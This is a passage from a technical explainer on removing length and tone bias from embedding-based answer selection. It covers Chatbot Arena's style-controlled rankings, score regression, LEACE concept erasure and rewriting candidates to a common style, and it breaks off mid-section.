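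The last column comes from a deliberate attack in which the researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost every bad answer was then short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. The resulting answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of *φ* reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, because the regression then attributed more of the losses to the model itself.

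### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a person enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *β* and assumes that A beats B with probability logistic(*β_A* − *β_B*).

In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a version with style features:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

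Here *f_k* is an answer's length in tokens or its number of headers, lists or bold passages, and *γ_k* is the weight of that feature. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The leaderboard then ranks models by *β* alone.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins about 56% of the time.

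When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The weight for one style feature can therefore reflect the effect of another that was left out, which is a good reason to include length and tone together.

Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

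### Adding tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and tone labels to the regression. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to judge the chatbot's manner and ignore how positive the subject was, so the labels measure tone more than sentiment.

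Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The table gives the tone weights from two regressions, one of which omits length and formatting.

| Tone | Tone and emojis only | With length and formatting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Positive | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Neutral | −0.046 | −0.026 |
| Negative | −0.052 | −0.043 |
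| Very negative | 0.001 | −0.003 |

Adding length and formatting to the regression shrank the gap between very positive and neutral tones from 0.088 to 0.054, so more than a third of the apparent advantage of an enthusiastic tone came from features that tend to accompany it. Length had a weight of 0.238, much larger than that of any tone, and the weight for emojis was close to zero.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for length, formatting or the models that wrote the answers, so they include those effects, and they may also include the effect of correctness. One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone is an answer that scolds the user and also gets a riddle wrong, concluding that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A voter could reject that answer for its tone or for its error.

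Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. The right tone depends on the prompt, and a single weight for each tone can't capture that.

LMArena calls the analysis observational and warns that positive answers may also be better answers. The regression controls for the recorded features, but it can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of unrecorded qualities that correlate with it.

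### How the leaderboard applies these controls now

Arena still uses the method to adjust for length and formatting. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry model with added features that control for style, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

Controlling for tone doesn't seem to have become standard. LMArena planned to extend this control to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, doesn't list this change. The dataset released that month with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* provided only token and formatting counts for style control.

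In May 2026, Arena added other terms to correct for the advantage an answer gets from being on the left and the advantage a model gets from being made by the same company as the earlier answers in a conversation. Both corrections apply to votes from a new source, direct chats that the site turns into comparisons. *SEAL Showdown*, a rival leaderboard, controls for loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

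The weights can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. A selector that handles refund questions and technical problems may need a separate adjustment for each.

### Applying the method to cosine scores

For a selector, the outcome is a cosine similarity instead of a vote, so an ordinary linear regression will do. If *s_ij* is the score of candidate *i* for prompt *j*, *n_ij* its length in tokens and *t_ij* its warmth rating, the model is

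$$s_{ij} = a_j + b \log_2 n_{ij} + c\,t_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The constant *a_j* accounts for everything the candidates for one prompt share, such as their topic, which prevents the confusion between prompts in the earlier example of opening hours and refunds. The slope *b* is the change in score for each doubling of length, *c* is the change for each point of warmth, and the remainder *e_ij* is the rest of the score. The selector keeps the candidate with the largest remainder.

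Suppose that similarity rises by 0.04 per doubling among answers of equal quality. A 400-token answer scores 0.79 and a 100-token answer scores 0.73, and both are equally warm. The longer answer is two doublings longer, so its score at 100 tokens would be

$$0.79 - 2(0.04) = 0.71$$

and the shorter answer wins. Adjusting both answers to 200 tokens instead gives 0.75 and 0.77, which leaves the same gap of 0.02.

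If the slope were below 0.03 per doubling, the longer answer would still win. Errors of this size matter more in a selector than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard averages hundreds of comparisons, so individual errors partly cancel, while a selector acts on each adjusted score.

The slope can also depend on the reference. In the earlier filler example, padding helped with a padded reference and hurt with a concise one. A single slope fitted to both kinds of reference could be near zero and correct neither. If the selector prefers answers about as long as the reference, a straight line in log length will miss that preference. Adding the term |log₂(*n*/*n_ref*)|, where *n_ref* is the length of the reference, would capture it.

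With consensus selection, the slope depends on the other candidates. Padding might raise an answer's score in a pool of mostly padded answers and lower it in a pool of concise ones, in which case an average slope would be wrong for both.

The rater should judge warmth without considering whether the response grants or refuses the request, as was intended for LMArena's labels. If a warm tone raises the score and the rater marks every refusal as cold, the adjustment will raise the scores of refusals, including those that wrongly deny a refund.

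### When the adjustment removes quality

The worked example assumes that 0.04 is the slope among answers of equal quality. A regression on a model's ordinary outputs estimates something else. If longer answers say more that is useful, and the score rises with useful content, the estimated slope combines both effects:

$$b_{\text{estimated}} = b_{\text{length}} + b_{\text{content}}$$

Suppose length itself adds 0.01 per doubling and the extra content that usually comes with it adds 0.03. The regression coefficient will be 0.04, and the selector will reject the longer answer. Subtracting only the effect of length would give that answer 0.79 − 0.02 = 0.77, which is higher than 0.73.

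LMSYS raises the same problem for votes. Explaining a reasoning question step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so a regression without a measure of quality may attribute the whole improvement to length.

The harm from this depends on the correlation *r* between quality and log length among answers to the same prompt. If a score measured quality perfectly, adjusting it for length would reduce its correlation with quality from 1 to √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.80 when *r* is 0.6. With ten candidates and normally distributed quality, the selected answer would then average 1.23 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54.

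The adjustment may still improve a biased score. The table gives a score's correlation with quality, assuming the score responds equally strongly to quality and length and to nothing else.

| Correlation between quality and length | Raw score | After ordinary regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The adjustment helps when *r* is below 0.5 and hurts when it is above. If the score responds half as strongly to length as to quality, the threshold falls to about 0.37.

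In the preference datasets mentioned earlier, the longer response won 56% to 63% of pairs, which gives a rough idea of realistic values of *r*. If quality and log length are jointly normal, the longer answer is better with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so these shares correspond to correlations of about 0.19 to 0.40. At those values, the adjustment would help a strongly biased selector but could harm a mildly biased one. These estimates depend on the quality of the labels, and would be too high if the labellers favoured length regardless of quality.

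The adjustment can also favor very short answers too much. With a slope of 0.04, a five-token fragment gains 0.17 relative to a 100-token answer, so a fragment that scored 0.60 would outrank a full answer that scored 0.73. This resembles the truncation attack on AlpacaEval, except that a model can produce fragments without anyone trying to exploit the adjustment. The developer can remove unfinished answers before scoring and limit the adjustment to the range of lengths used to estimate the slope. A length term that levels off, like the tanh in AlpacaEval's regression, would also help.

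### Estimating the slope from edited answers

Edited answers make it possible to estimate the effect of length without the effect of content. The developer adds padding to a set of answers, as in the edit tests, and records how much each score changes. Since the content stays the same, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i \Delta x_i\,\Delta s_i}{\sum_i \Delta x_i^2}$$

where Δ*x_i* is the change in log₂ length and Δ*s_i* is the change in score. If every edit doubles the length, this is simply the average change in score. Suppose that the average is 0.01 over 400 answers, each from a different prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.0015, small enough to distinguish 0.01 from the 0.04 in the ordinary outputs.

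The developer can estimate the slope for warmth the same way, using warm and neutral versions of equal length. With crossed versions, like those in the balanced sets, the developer can estimate both slopes together and check whether the effects are additive, as the regression assumes. For example, warmth might matter less in a long answer because the warm phrases make up a smaller part of it.

The padding has to resemble what the model writes, because the padding's subject and position also affect the embedding. Having people identify padding in real answers and then removing it would give a more realistic slope than adding invented sentences, but it would take more work.

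Even an accurate padding slope corrects imperfectly for length. If every sentence in the 400-token answer is useful, the adjustment still subtracts 0.02. This penalty is much smaller than the 0.08 from ordinary outputs, but it could decide a close choice. To avoid it, the developer would have to measure how much of each answer is padding, which can't be determined from a token count.

Quality labels are an alternative to editing that takes less work. Adding the label to the regression gives the slope among candidates with the same label. But a label of "correct" or "wrong" captures only part of quality, so if the labels have no length bias, this slope will usually fall between the ordinary slope and the one from edited answers.

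### Why one pool can't supply its own slope

It may seem natural to fit a separate line to each pool, since the effect of length can differ between prompts. Ten candidates are too few for this. If *σ_e* is the standard deviation of the remainder and *σ_x* that of log₂ length, the standard error of the slope from one pool is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_x\sqrt{N-1}}$$

Replies that average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40 have a *σ_x* of about 0.5. If *σ_e* is 0.05, a pool of ten candidates gives a standard error of 0.05/(0.5 × 3) = 0.033 for the slope. For a true slope of 0.04, a typical 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.12, so one pool often wouldn't be enough to tell whether length raises or lowers the score. Estimating one common slope from 400 such pools reduces the standard error to 0.0017.

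A separate line can also prevent an unusual candidate from winning. Suppose that nine answers have 100 tokens each and the tenth has 400. The fitted line passes through the average score of the nine and the score of the tenth. The long answer's remainder is therefore zero whether it scores 0.60 or 0.95. Unless the nine shorter answers all have the same score, at least one of them has a positive remainder and beats it.

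Dubois and colleagues avoided a similar shortage of data by estimating the difficulty of each instruction once, from all models together, and reusing those values when they adjusted each model's score. A selector can likewise use one slope, estimated in advance, for all prompts of the same type.

If the true slopes differ between prompts, the developer can combine the common slope with the pool's own estimate. The best weight for the pool's estimate is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true slopes across prompts and *SE* is the standard error from one pool. With a *τ* of 0.01 and the standard error of 0.033 above, the weight is about 8%, so the combined slope for a pool of ten would barely differ from the common slope.

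## Removing length and tone from the embedding

Linear erasure edits finished embeddings so that no linear model can predict a chosen attribute from them. It does this before the selector compares the embeddings, whereas regression corrects the selector's scores afterward. Erasure doesn't change the encoder, unlike TempScale, which changes how the encoder weighs its tokens.

Researchers have used erasure to remove a document's language or source from its embedding, which greatly improved search and clustering. Those experiments didn't cover length or tone, so any benefit to a selector is still only inferred.

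### How erasure changes the dot product

In the additive model of Fan and colleagues, a dot product depends on content *Z*, known confounders *C* (here, length), and unknown confounders *U*. Each has its own matrix *B*, which sets how strongly it affects the embedding.

Erasure multiplies every embedding by a matrix *P* for which *PB_c* = 0. Leaving out the noise, the dot product of two edited embeddings is

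$$\tilde{x}_0^\top \tilde{x}_1 = z_0^\top\tilde\Gamma_{zz}z_1 + z_0^\top\tilde\Gamma_{zu}u_1 + u_0^\top\tilde\Gamma_{uz}z_1 + u_0^\top\tilde\Gamma_{uu}u_1$$

The lowercase letters are the values for the two texts, and each matrix Γ̃ combines two of the edited *B* matrices. Every term involving length has disappeared, but the terms for unknown confounders remain. *P* can also distort the content terms if content and length share directions in the embedding space, and Fan and colleagues warn that this could introduce another bias.

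### LEACE step by step

The usual way to find *P* is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived. It looks for the smallest average change to the embeddings that removes all covariance with the attribute:

$$\min_{P,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX+b-X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(PX+b,\,C)=0$$

For a yes-or-no attribute such as warmth, the constraint means that warm answers and all other answers have the same average vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A linear model's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so groups with equal averages get the same average output. Equal averages also make the Attribute Alignment Gap for warmth zero on the fitting data, if the gap is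 computed with dot products.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

1. Subtract the average embedding *μ* and multiply by *W*, which "whitens" the data: it stretches and rotates the vectors until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
2. Apply *Π*, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions that covary with the attribute.
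3. Undo the whitening with *W⁺* and subtract the result from the original embedding.

With a single attribute, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{v}{\text{Var}(\hat{C})}\,\hat{C}(x), \qquad v = \text{Cov}(X,C)$$

where *Ĉ(x)* is how far above or below average a linear regression on the embedding predicts the attribute to be. LEACE therefore predicts an answer's length from its vector, then subtracts the shift that usually accompanies that prediction.

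A two-dimensional example shows why LEACE changes embeddings less than deleting a direction does. Suppose embeddings have two entries, both averaging zero, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Log length correlates with the second entry but not with the first. Deleting the second entry moves the point (2, 3) to (2, 0). LEACE moves it to (2, 1), because it replaces the second entry with half of the first, which is the best estimate of the second entry that contains no linear information about length. Across the dataset, the average squared change is 0.5 with LEACE and 1.0 with deletion.

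If the embedding's entries were uncorrelated and had equal variances, removing a single direction would give the same result as LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the more general result that removing a single direction is a special case of LEACE for standardised data.

### Tests on source and language

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE with ten encoders. In the clustering tests, they combined newspaper articles, executive orders and summaries of US congressional bills, and sorted them into 21 clusters to match 21 known topics. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's most common topic. In the search tests, they used each document as a query to find its counterpart, such as the same court case in another language. They measured recall@1, the share of queries for which the counterpart ranked first.

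| Task (attribute erased) | MiniLM, before and after | E5-large, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering bills and news, purity (source) | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.37 |
| Same US case in LexisNexis and Wikipedia, Recall@1 (source) | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Same news event in English and another language, Recall@1 (language) | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.59 |
| Same Swiss case in German and Italian, Recall@1 (language) | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.83 |

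The German and Italian result shows that the method can uncover shared content only if the model has encoded it. E5-large is multilingual and had already encoded the shared content, which the difference between the languages obscured. MiniLM isn't multilingual and had encoded little shared content, so removing the language difference barely helped.

Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same documents they then searched, though without using information about which documents matched. A selector, however, has to handle new answers. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, fitted erasers on part of each corpus and tested them on the remaining documents. For Swiss cases in three languages, the share of counterparts among the top ten results still rose from 49% to 97% with a small version of E5.

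Fan and colleagues checked for side effects by applying two of their erasers to 16 outside benchmarks for search and sentence similarity. The largest drop in any score was 0.009. This is reassuring, but the test was mild because each eraser removed one direction out of several hundred, and that direction probably had little to do with the benchmark tasks.

The gains were largest where the erased attribute dominated the embeddings. Across the search tests, the improvement correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the main direction. Sentiment accounts for only 2% to 7% of the variance in the film reviews that Moghadasi studied, so erasing it might do little for texts on mixed subjects. Sentiment could account for much more of the variance among answers to the same prompt.

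Erasure didn't always help. Erasing the news source from the embeddings of English articles brought no improvement when there were dozens of sources, many with only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite mixed results from an earlier study of multilingual search, and suggest that erasure may work less well when a short query is matched with a long document. A selector that compares long answers with a one-line reference has the same mismatch in length.

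### Erasing a number such as length

LEACE also works when the attribute is a number, such as log length, but the guarantee is weaker. According to Belrose and colleagues, the guarantee then covers only ordinary least-squares regression, which cannot predict log length from the edited embeddings any better than always guessing the average log length.

LEACE can leave nonlinear information about length in the embedding. Suppose answers have 100, 200 or 400 tokens in equal numbers, and one entry of the embedding is equally high for the short and long answers and low for the medium ones. That entry has no covariance with log length, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A selector with a medium-length reference could still favour medium-length answers.

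Sorting the answers into groups by length and erasing the group labels with LEACE solves this, because every group then has the same average vector. Using more groups can remove more of the embedding, with at most two directions removed for three groups and at most nine for ten.

If a shop's refund questions get longer replies than its questions about opening hours, an eraser fitted on all the replies together will partly remove the difference between the two subjects. To prevent this, the developer can subtract each pool's average from its embeddings and log lengths before fitting. The fit also needs many more answers than the embedding has entries. With fewer answers than entries, a regression can reproduce the length of every answer in the fitting data but will predict the lengths of new answers poorly.

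Since the length of an answer is easy to count, the developer doesn't have to predict it from the embedding. The alternative is to regress the embeddings on log length and subtract the part that the regression explains:

$$x - \frac{v}{\text{Var}(C)}\,(C-\bar{C})$$

With a fixed reference *g* and plain dot products, this is the same as the score regression described earlier, with slope *g* · *v* / Var(*C*). The slope now depends on the reference, so padded and concise references automatically get different corrections.

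### Rescaling the edited vectors

Erasure changes the norms of the embedding vectors, and cosine similarity then divides each vector by its norm. This normalization can remove some of the remaining effect of text length or bring that effect back.

Rescaling helps in the earlier filler example, where a half-filler reference made a padded wrong answer beat a concise correct one. Suppose the eraser removes exactly the filler direction.

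| Answer | Half-filler reference, before | Concise reference, before | Either reference, erased and rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise and correct | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded and correct | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Concise and wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Without rescaling, the padded answers would keep shorter vectors, and their scores against the concise reference wouldn't change at all. Rescaling undoes the dilution.

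If an encoder places long texts close together, rescaling the vectors to unit length after erasure can favor long answers. Suppose that, after erasure, two short answers have the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and two long ones have (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1). Both pairs average (0.5, 0), as LEACE requires, and all four answers have a dot product of 0.5 with the reference (1, 0). After rescaling, the short answers score 0.71 and the long ones 0.98.

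One remedy is to rescale the embeddings, then erase length and tone from them, and compare the results with plain dot products. Belrose and colleagues used this order inside language models, applying LEACE immediately after each normalisation step. If every prompt uses the same exemplars, the scores have exactly zero covariance with log length on the data used to fit the eraser, because a dot product with a fixed vector is a linear function of the embedding. With a different reference for each prompt, or with consensus selection, the scores no longer have this guarantee.

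### Erasure without labels

Length is easy to measure, but tone requires ratings, and a developer may not know every confounder. Kiepura and colleagues tested three methods on six collections of documents. All three methods use only the embeddings to find the directions to erase.

The simplest method, PCA-1, removes the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Another method sorts the embeddings into clusters, then uses the cluster numbers as labels for LEACE. The most complex method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them. It then selects the 32 directions whose activity best matches the clusters and uses LEACE to erase the embeddings' positions along them.

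The table gives the results for the Swiss cases in three languages. Leakage is the AUC of a newly trained model that predicts the language, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is the share of counterparts among the top ten search results.

| Method | Linear leakage | Nonlinear leakage | Counterparts found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No erasure | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49% |
| PCA-1 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 90% |
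| Clusters | 0.577 | 0.924 | 97% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.838 | 92% |
| True language labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 97% |

Clustering worked as well as supervised erasure here because the clusters were almost exactly the three languages. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources, the clusters matched the sources well for the small E5 encoder but not at all for MiniLM. Erasing MiniLM's clusters removed almost no information about the source.

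Kiepura and colleagues distinguish this failure, finding the wrong directions, from removing too few of the right ones. PCA-1 removed too few in the Swiss test because it removed only one direction, and three languages need two. Removing a second direction cut the linear leakage from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised the share of counterparts found to 97%.

Methods that remove the main differences between embeddings look risky for a selector. Those differences usually come from the subject of the text, so the methods could erase the subject instead of the tone. If the developer first subtracts each pool's average, the main remaining difference might be between correct and incorrect answers, and the methods could erase that instead.

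The two studies report different effects from removing the main direction. When Fan and colleagues applied this method to outside benchmarks, MiniLM's score on a set of questions about consumer contracts fell from 0.656 to 0.018. Kiepura and colleagues found only small changes on a similar set of legal tasks. Removing one of 384 directions shouldn't make an embedding nearly useless for search, so a difference in implementation seems the most likely explanation.

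### What nonlinear models can still recover

Even when erasure used the true labels, a nonlinear model (a small neural network) could still recover most of the information about language, with an AUC of 0.923. Yet the share of counterparts found almost doubled. Erasure can therefore improve similarity scores without hiding the attribute.

This is probably because a dot product responds mainly to the average offset between languages, which LEACE removes. A neural network can also use subtler patterns, such as a difference in how widely the vectors spread. These patterns matter for a selector only if they affect the ranking, as they did in the rescaling example.

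Removing more directions doesn't necessarily help. The sparse autoencoder reduced nonlinear leakage the most in the Swiss test but found fewer counterparts than supervised erasure. On the clustering task with 21 topics, it left less linear leakage than PCA-1 (0.713 against 0.892) but produced less pure clusters (0.263 against 0.318). Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is intractable in general to prevent every nonlinear model from recovering an attribute without damaging the rest of the embedding.

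### Separating style from content

Warmth and length are only two aspects of style. A developer could try to remove style as a whole by treating the output of a style encoder as the attribute to erase. A style encoder is a model trained to give similar vectors to texts in a similar style, whatever their subject.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) uses LEACE to erase one encoder's entire embedding from another's, and shows how this can remove too much. In one constructed case, the two embeddings have the same number of entries and the covariance matrix between them is invertible, so every direction in one has some covariance with the other. Exact erasure then turns every vector into zero, even though some of the covariances are small. Erasing only the few main directions of the style vectors would avoid this but leave some style behind.

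Another approach is to separate style from content while training the encoder. Kiepura and colleagues mention adversarial training, which rewards the encoder for making an attribute hard for a second model to recover. Xiao and colleagues do something similar for length by training the encoder to treat a text and a longer copy, made by repeating it, as a match.

The same idea could work for tone if the developer used warm and neutral versions of an answer as matching pairs, and a version with the opposite verdict as a hard negative. When Sparacino and colleagues made their encoder more sensitive to stance in arguments, it also became less precise about the subject, which suggests that the same might happen here.

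### When the attribute goes with quality

If longer answers are usually better, erasing length can remove information about quality, just as score regression can. Belrose and colleagues measured a similar loss after erasing gender from the embeddings of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the average accuracy gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Erasing length would cause a larger loss if length and quality were more closely linked than gender and profession.

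Erasure can also leave a length bias among answers of equal quality. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result for two associated yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an answer is long and whether it is good. If erasure equalises the average embeddings of long and short answers, it must either remove the linear signal for quality or leave a difference between long and short answers of the same quality.

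Suppose half of the answers are long, and 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones are correct. After erasure, correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones of the same length. For long and short answers to have equal averages, the scores must look like this:

| Answer | Score after erasure |
| --- | --- |
| Short and correct | 1.0 |
| Long and correct | 0.6 |
| Short and wrong | 0.0 |
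| Long and wrong | −0.4 |

Long and short answers both score 0.3 on average, so a test that pools all the answers shows no length effect. But a long answer scores 0.4 points less than a short one of equal quality. Removing that penalty while keeping the overall averages equal requires also removing the one-point advantage of correct answers.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE with a variant called SPLINCE, which adds a constraint that preserves the covariance between the embeddings and a task label such as correctness. This constraint protects the quality signal, but it can't resolve the conflict, because SPLINCE still equalises the overall averages.

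He and colleagues instead equalise the averages separately within each task group, which here would mean among correct answers and among wrong ones. Their method needs quality labels only when fitting the eraser. They tested it on images, including chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis. The method recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis.

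A crossed evaluation set, in which half of the long answers and half of the short ones are correct, avoids the conflict because equalising the overall averages doesn't require a length penalty. The developer can fit the eraser on some of the crossed prompts and keep the rest for testing.

### Erasing sentiment can erase the verdict

Removing sentiment is riskier than removing tone. "We can refund your kettle" and "We can't refund your kettle" already have very similar embeddings, and part of the small difference between them probably lies along the sentiment direction. Erasing that direction would make it harder for the selector to reject a reply with the wrong verdict. The same risk applies to summaries of reviews and any other task where a positive or negative judgment is part of the content.

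Erasing tone can also remove information about the verdict if the tone labels correlate with it. When most refusals in the fitting data are cold and most approvals are warm, the warmth direction also separates refusals from approvals. The developer should therefore fit the eraser on warm and neutral versions of the same answers, with equal numbers of refusals in both groups.

### Using an eraser on new data

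An eraser has to be refitted when the encoder changes. It may also stop working when the answers change. For example, if the padding in the fitting data consists of thanks and reassurance, the eraser may not remove the effect of legal disclaimers, which probably shift the embedding in another direction.

Kiepura and colleagues measured how much erasers harm other tasks by applying them unchanged to five legal search benchmarks. Erasers that removed a few directions generally had small effects. The sparse autoencoder eraser, which removed 32 directions, lowered the average nDCG@10 by 0.007 to 0.020. They didn't test whether the erasers still removed the intended attribute from new kinds of text.

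### Checking an eraser

Leakage and usefulness need separate tests, because either can improve without the other. The following procedure adapts Kiepura and colleagues' method for a selector.

1. Divide the data by prompt, so that every answer to a prompt, including edited versions, falls in the same half. Fit the eraser on one half only, including any choice of length groups.
2. Apply the finished eraser to the other half and train new models there to predict length and warmth, one linear and one nonlinear. Test them on prompts they haven't seen.
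3. Repeat the leakage test separately for correct and wrong answers, to find any length bias that the overall averages hide.
4. Run the selector on the edited embeddings. Measure its accuracy on ordinary and length-balanced sets, and check that it still reacts to a reversed verdict.
5. Measure the correlation between the final scores and length within each prompt, after any rescaling, and repeat the padding and tone edits.
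6. Compare the results with those from erasing the same number of random directions, a control that Belrose and colleagues used to separate the effect of losing an attribute from the effect of any edit.

Separate test data are essential because, after LEACE, the best linear model for a yes-or-no attribute has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, whether or not the attribute can still be predicted in new answers. In the Swiss test, the linear AUC on new documents was 0.577 even with the true labels.

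High nonlinear leakage is acceptable in an eraser if padding no longer affects the final scores. An eraser that makes the selector less accurate on the length-balanced set, or insensitive to a reversed verdict, shouldn't be kept just because its leakage is low.

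## Comparing content apart from its wording

A developer can change the text that the selector compares instead of correcting a score or an embedding. If the encoder receives only "30 days" and "60 days" from two candidates, a friendly greeting can't raise either one's score. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Method | Input | What the selector compares | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
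| Answer extraction | Candidates containing a short final answer | The short answers | Often just a text-matching rule |
| Rewriting | Any candidates | Versions with the same length and tone | At least one model call per candidate |
| Claim checking | Candidates that state facts | Lists of separate claims | Dozens of calls per candidate |

### Extracting the final answer

In answer extraction, a rule or small model finds the final answer in each candidate and standardises its notation, and the encoder embeds only that answer. Nguyen and colleagues used extraction in their consensus selector, which did much better than selectors that embedded whole reasoning traces. The basic version takes little compute because it needs one short embedding per candidate and no pairwise comparisons.

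Extraction can help the selector choose a correct answer even when most samples are wrong. In the physics question described earlier, the researchers also tried a pool of only seven samples, in which three were correct and the four wrong ones gave three different answers. The selector chose a correct answer, at a cosine distance of 0.498 from the centre, compared with 0.609 or more for the wrong ones. If all four wrong samples had made the same mistake, the selector would probably have chosen one of them.

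The method fails when there is no short answer to extract. For example, a reply about a broken kettle may contain a refund decision, a deadline and an address. The developer can extract these as separate fields and compare them exactly. This also avoids confusing "can refund" with "can't refund", which have similar embeddings. But the comparison misses anything without a field, such as an unexpected safety warning. Extraction also discards the reasoning, so a lucky guess looks the same as a sound solution.

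### Rewriting candidates to a common form

Rewriting works on longer answers. A language model rewrites every candidate, and the reference if there is one, in the same neutral tone and at about the same length. The selector compares the rewrites and returns the original version of the winner.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested a similar step on complaints to US financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles typical of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing, and its decisions were slightly more favorable when the complaint was in a college-educated or higher-status style. Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style reduced the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%. Changes in the facts still affected GPT-4o-mini's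 decisions about as much as before.

However, the rewriting didn't make individual decisions more stable, and two versions of the same complaint could still get different outcomes. This matters for a selector because it chooses separately for each prompt, so errors won't necessarily average out. The same rewriting also reversed two of the gaps in another decision system, so a developer would need to test the rewriting with the encoder in use.

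The common style used to compare answers doesn't have to be neutral. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in a humorous style before a language model judged them. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own answers fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. The remaining preference may reflect content.

The main risk is that rewriting changes the facts. Priest had two outside language models check a sample of rewrites. One found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, although the rewriting instructions were to preserve every fact. If such changes occurred independently at those rates, 29% or 71% of ten-candidate pools would contain at least one.

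Caveats are especially easy to lose. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) rewrites sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its prompts forbid modal hedges such as "may" and "might", and the stricter one requires 12 to 18 words per sentence. In a shop's chatbot, the ban on hedges could turn "We may be able to refund your kettle" into "We can refund your kettle".

Requiring a fixed length can also change an answer's content. An answer with four useful facts may lose one, and an answer with two may gain filler. An upper limit is safer than an exact target because short answers don't need padding.

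If the rewriter corrects an error, such as a wrong return period, the selector scores the corrected text but the customer receives the original. Returning the rewritten text avoids this mismatch but makes the reply flatter.

Embedding similarity can't reliably detect changes to a text's verdict or caveats. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that even heavily rewritten personal stories kept a MiniLM similarity above 83% to the originals, and took this as confirmation that the rewriting changed form and not content. But adding "not" to a sentence barely lowers its cosine similarity to the original, so a high score doesn't show that the verdict and caveats were preserved. Comparing numbers, negations and conditions directly would be a better check.

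### Does rewriting remove a bias or mask it?

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, studied whether rewriting search queries makes retrievers less biased. A query plays the role of a selector's reference, so the study is closer to rewriting the reference than the candidates. The researchers used the paired documents of Fayyaz and colleagues to test whether six retrievers prefer short documents, early answers, exact word matches and repeated names.

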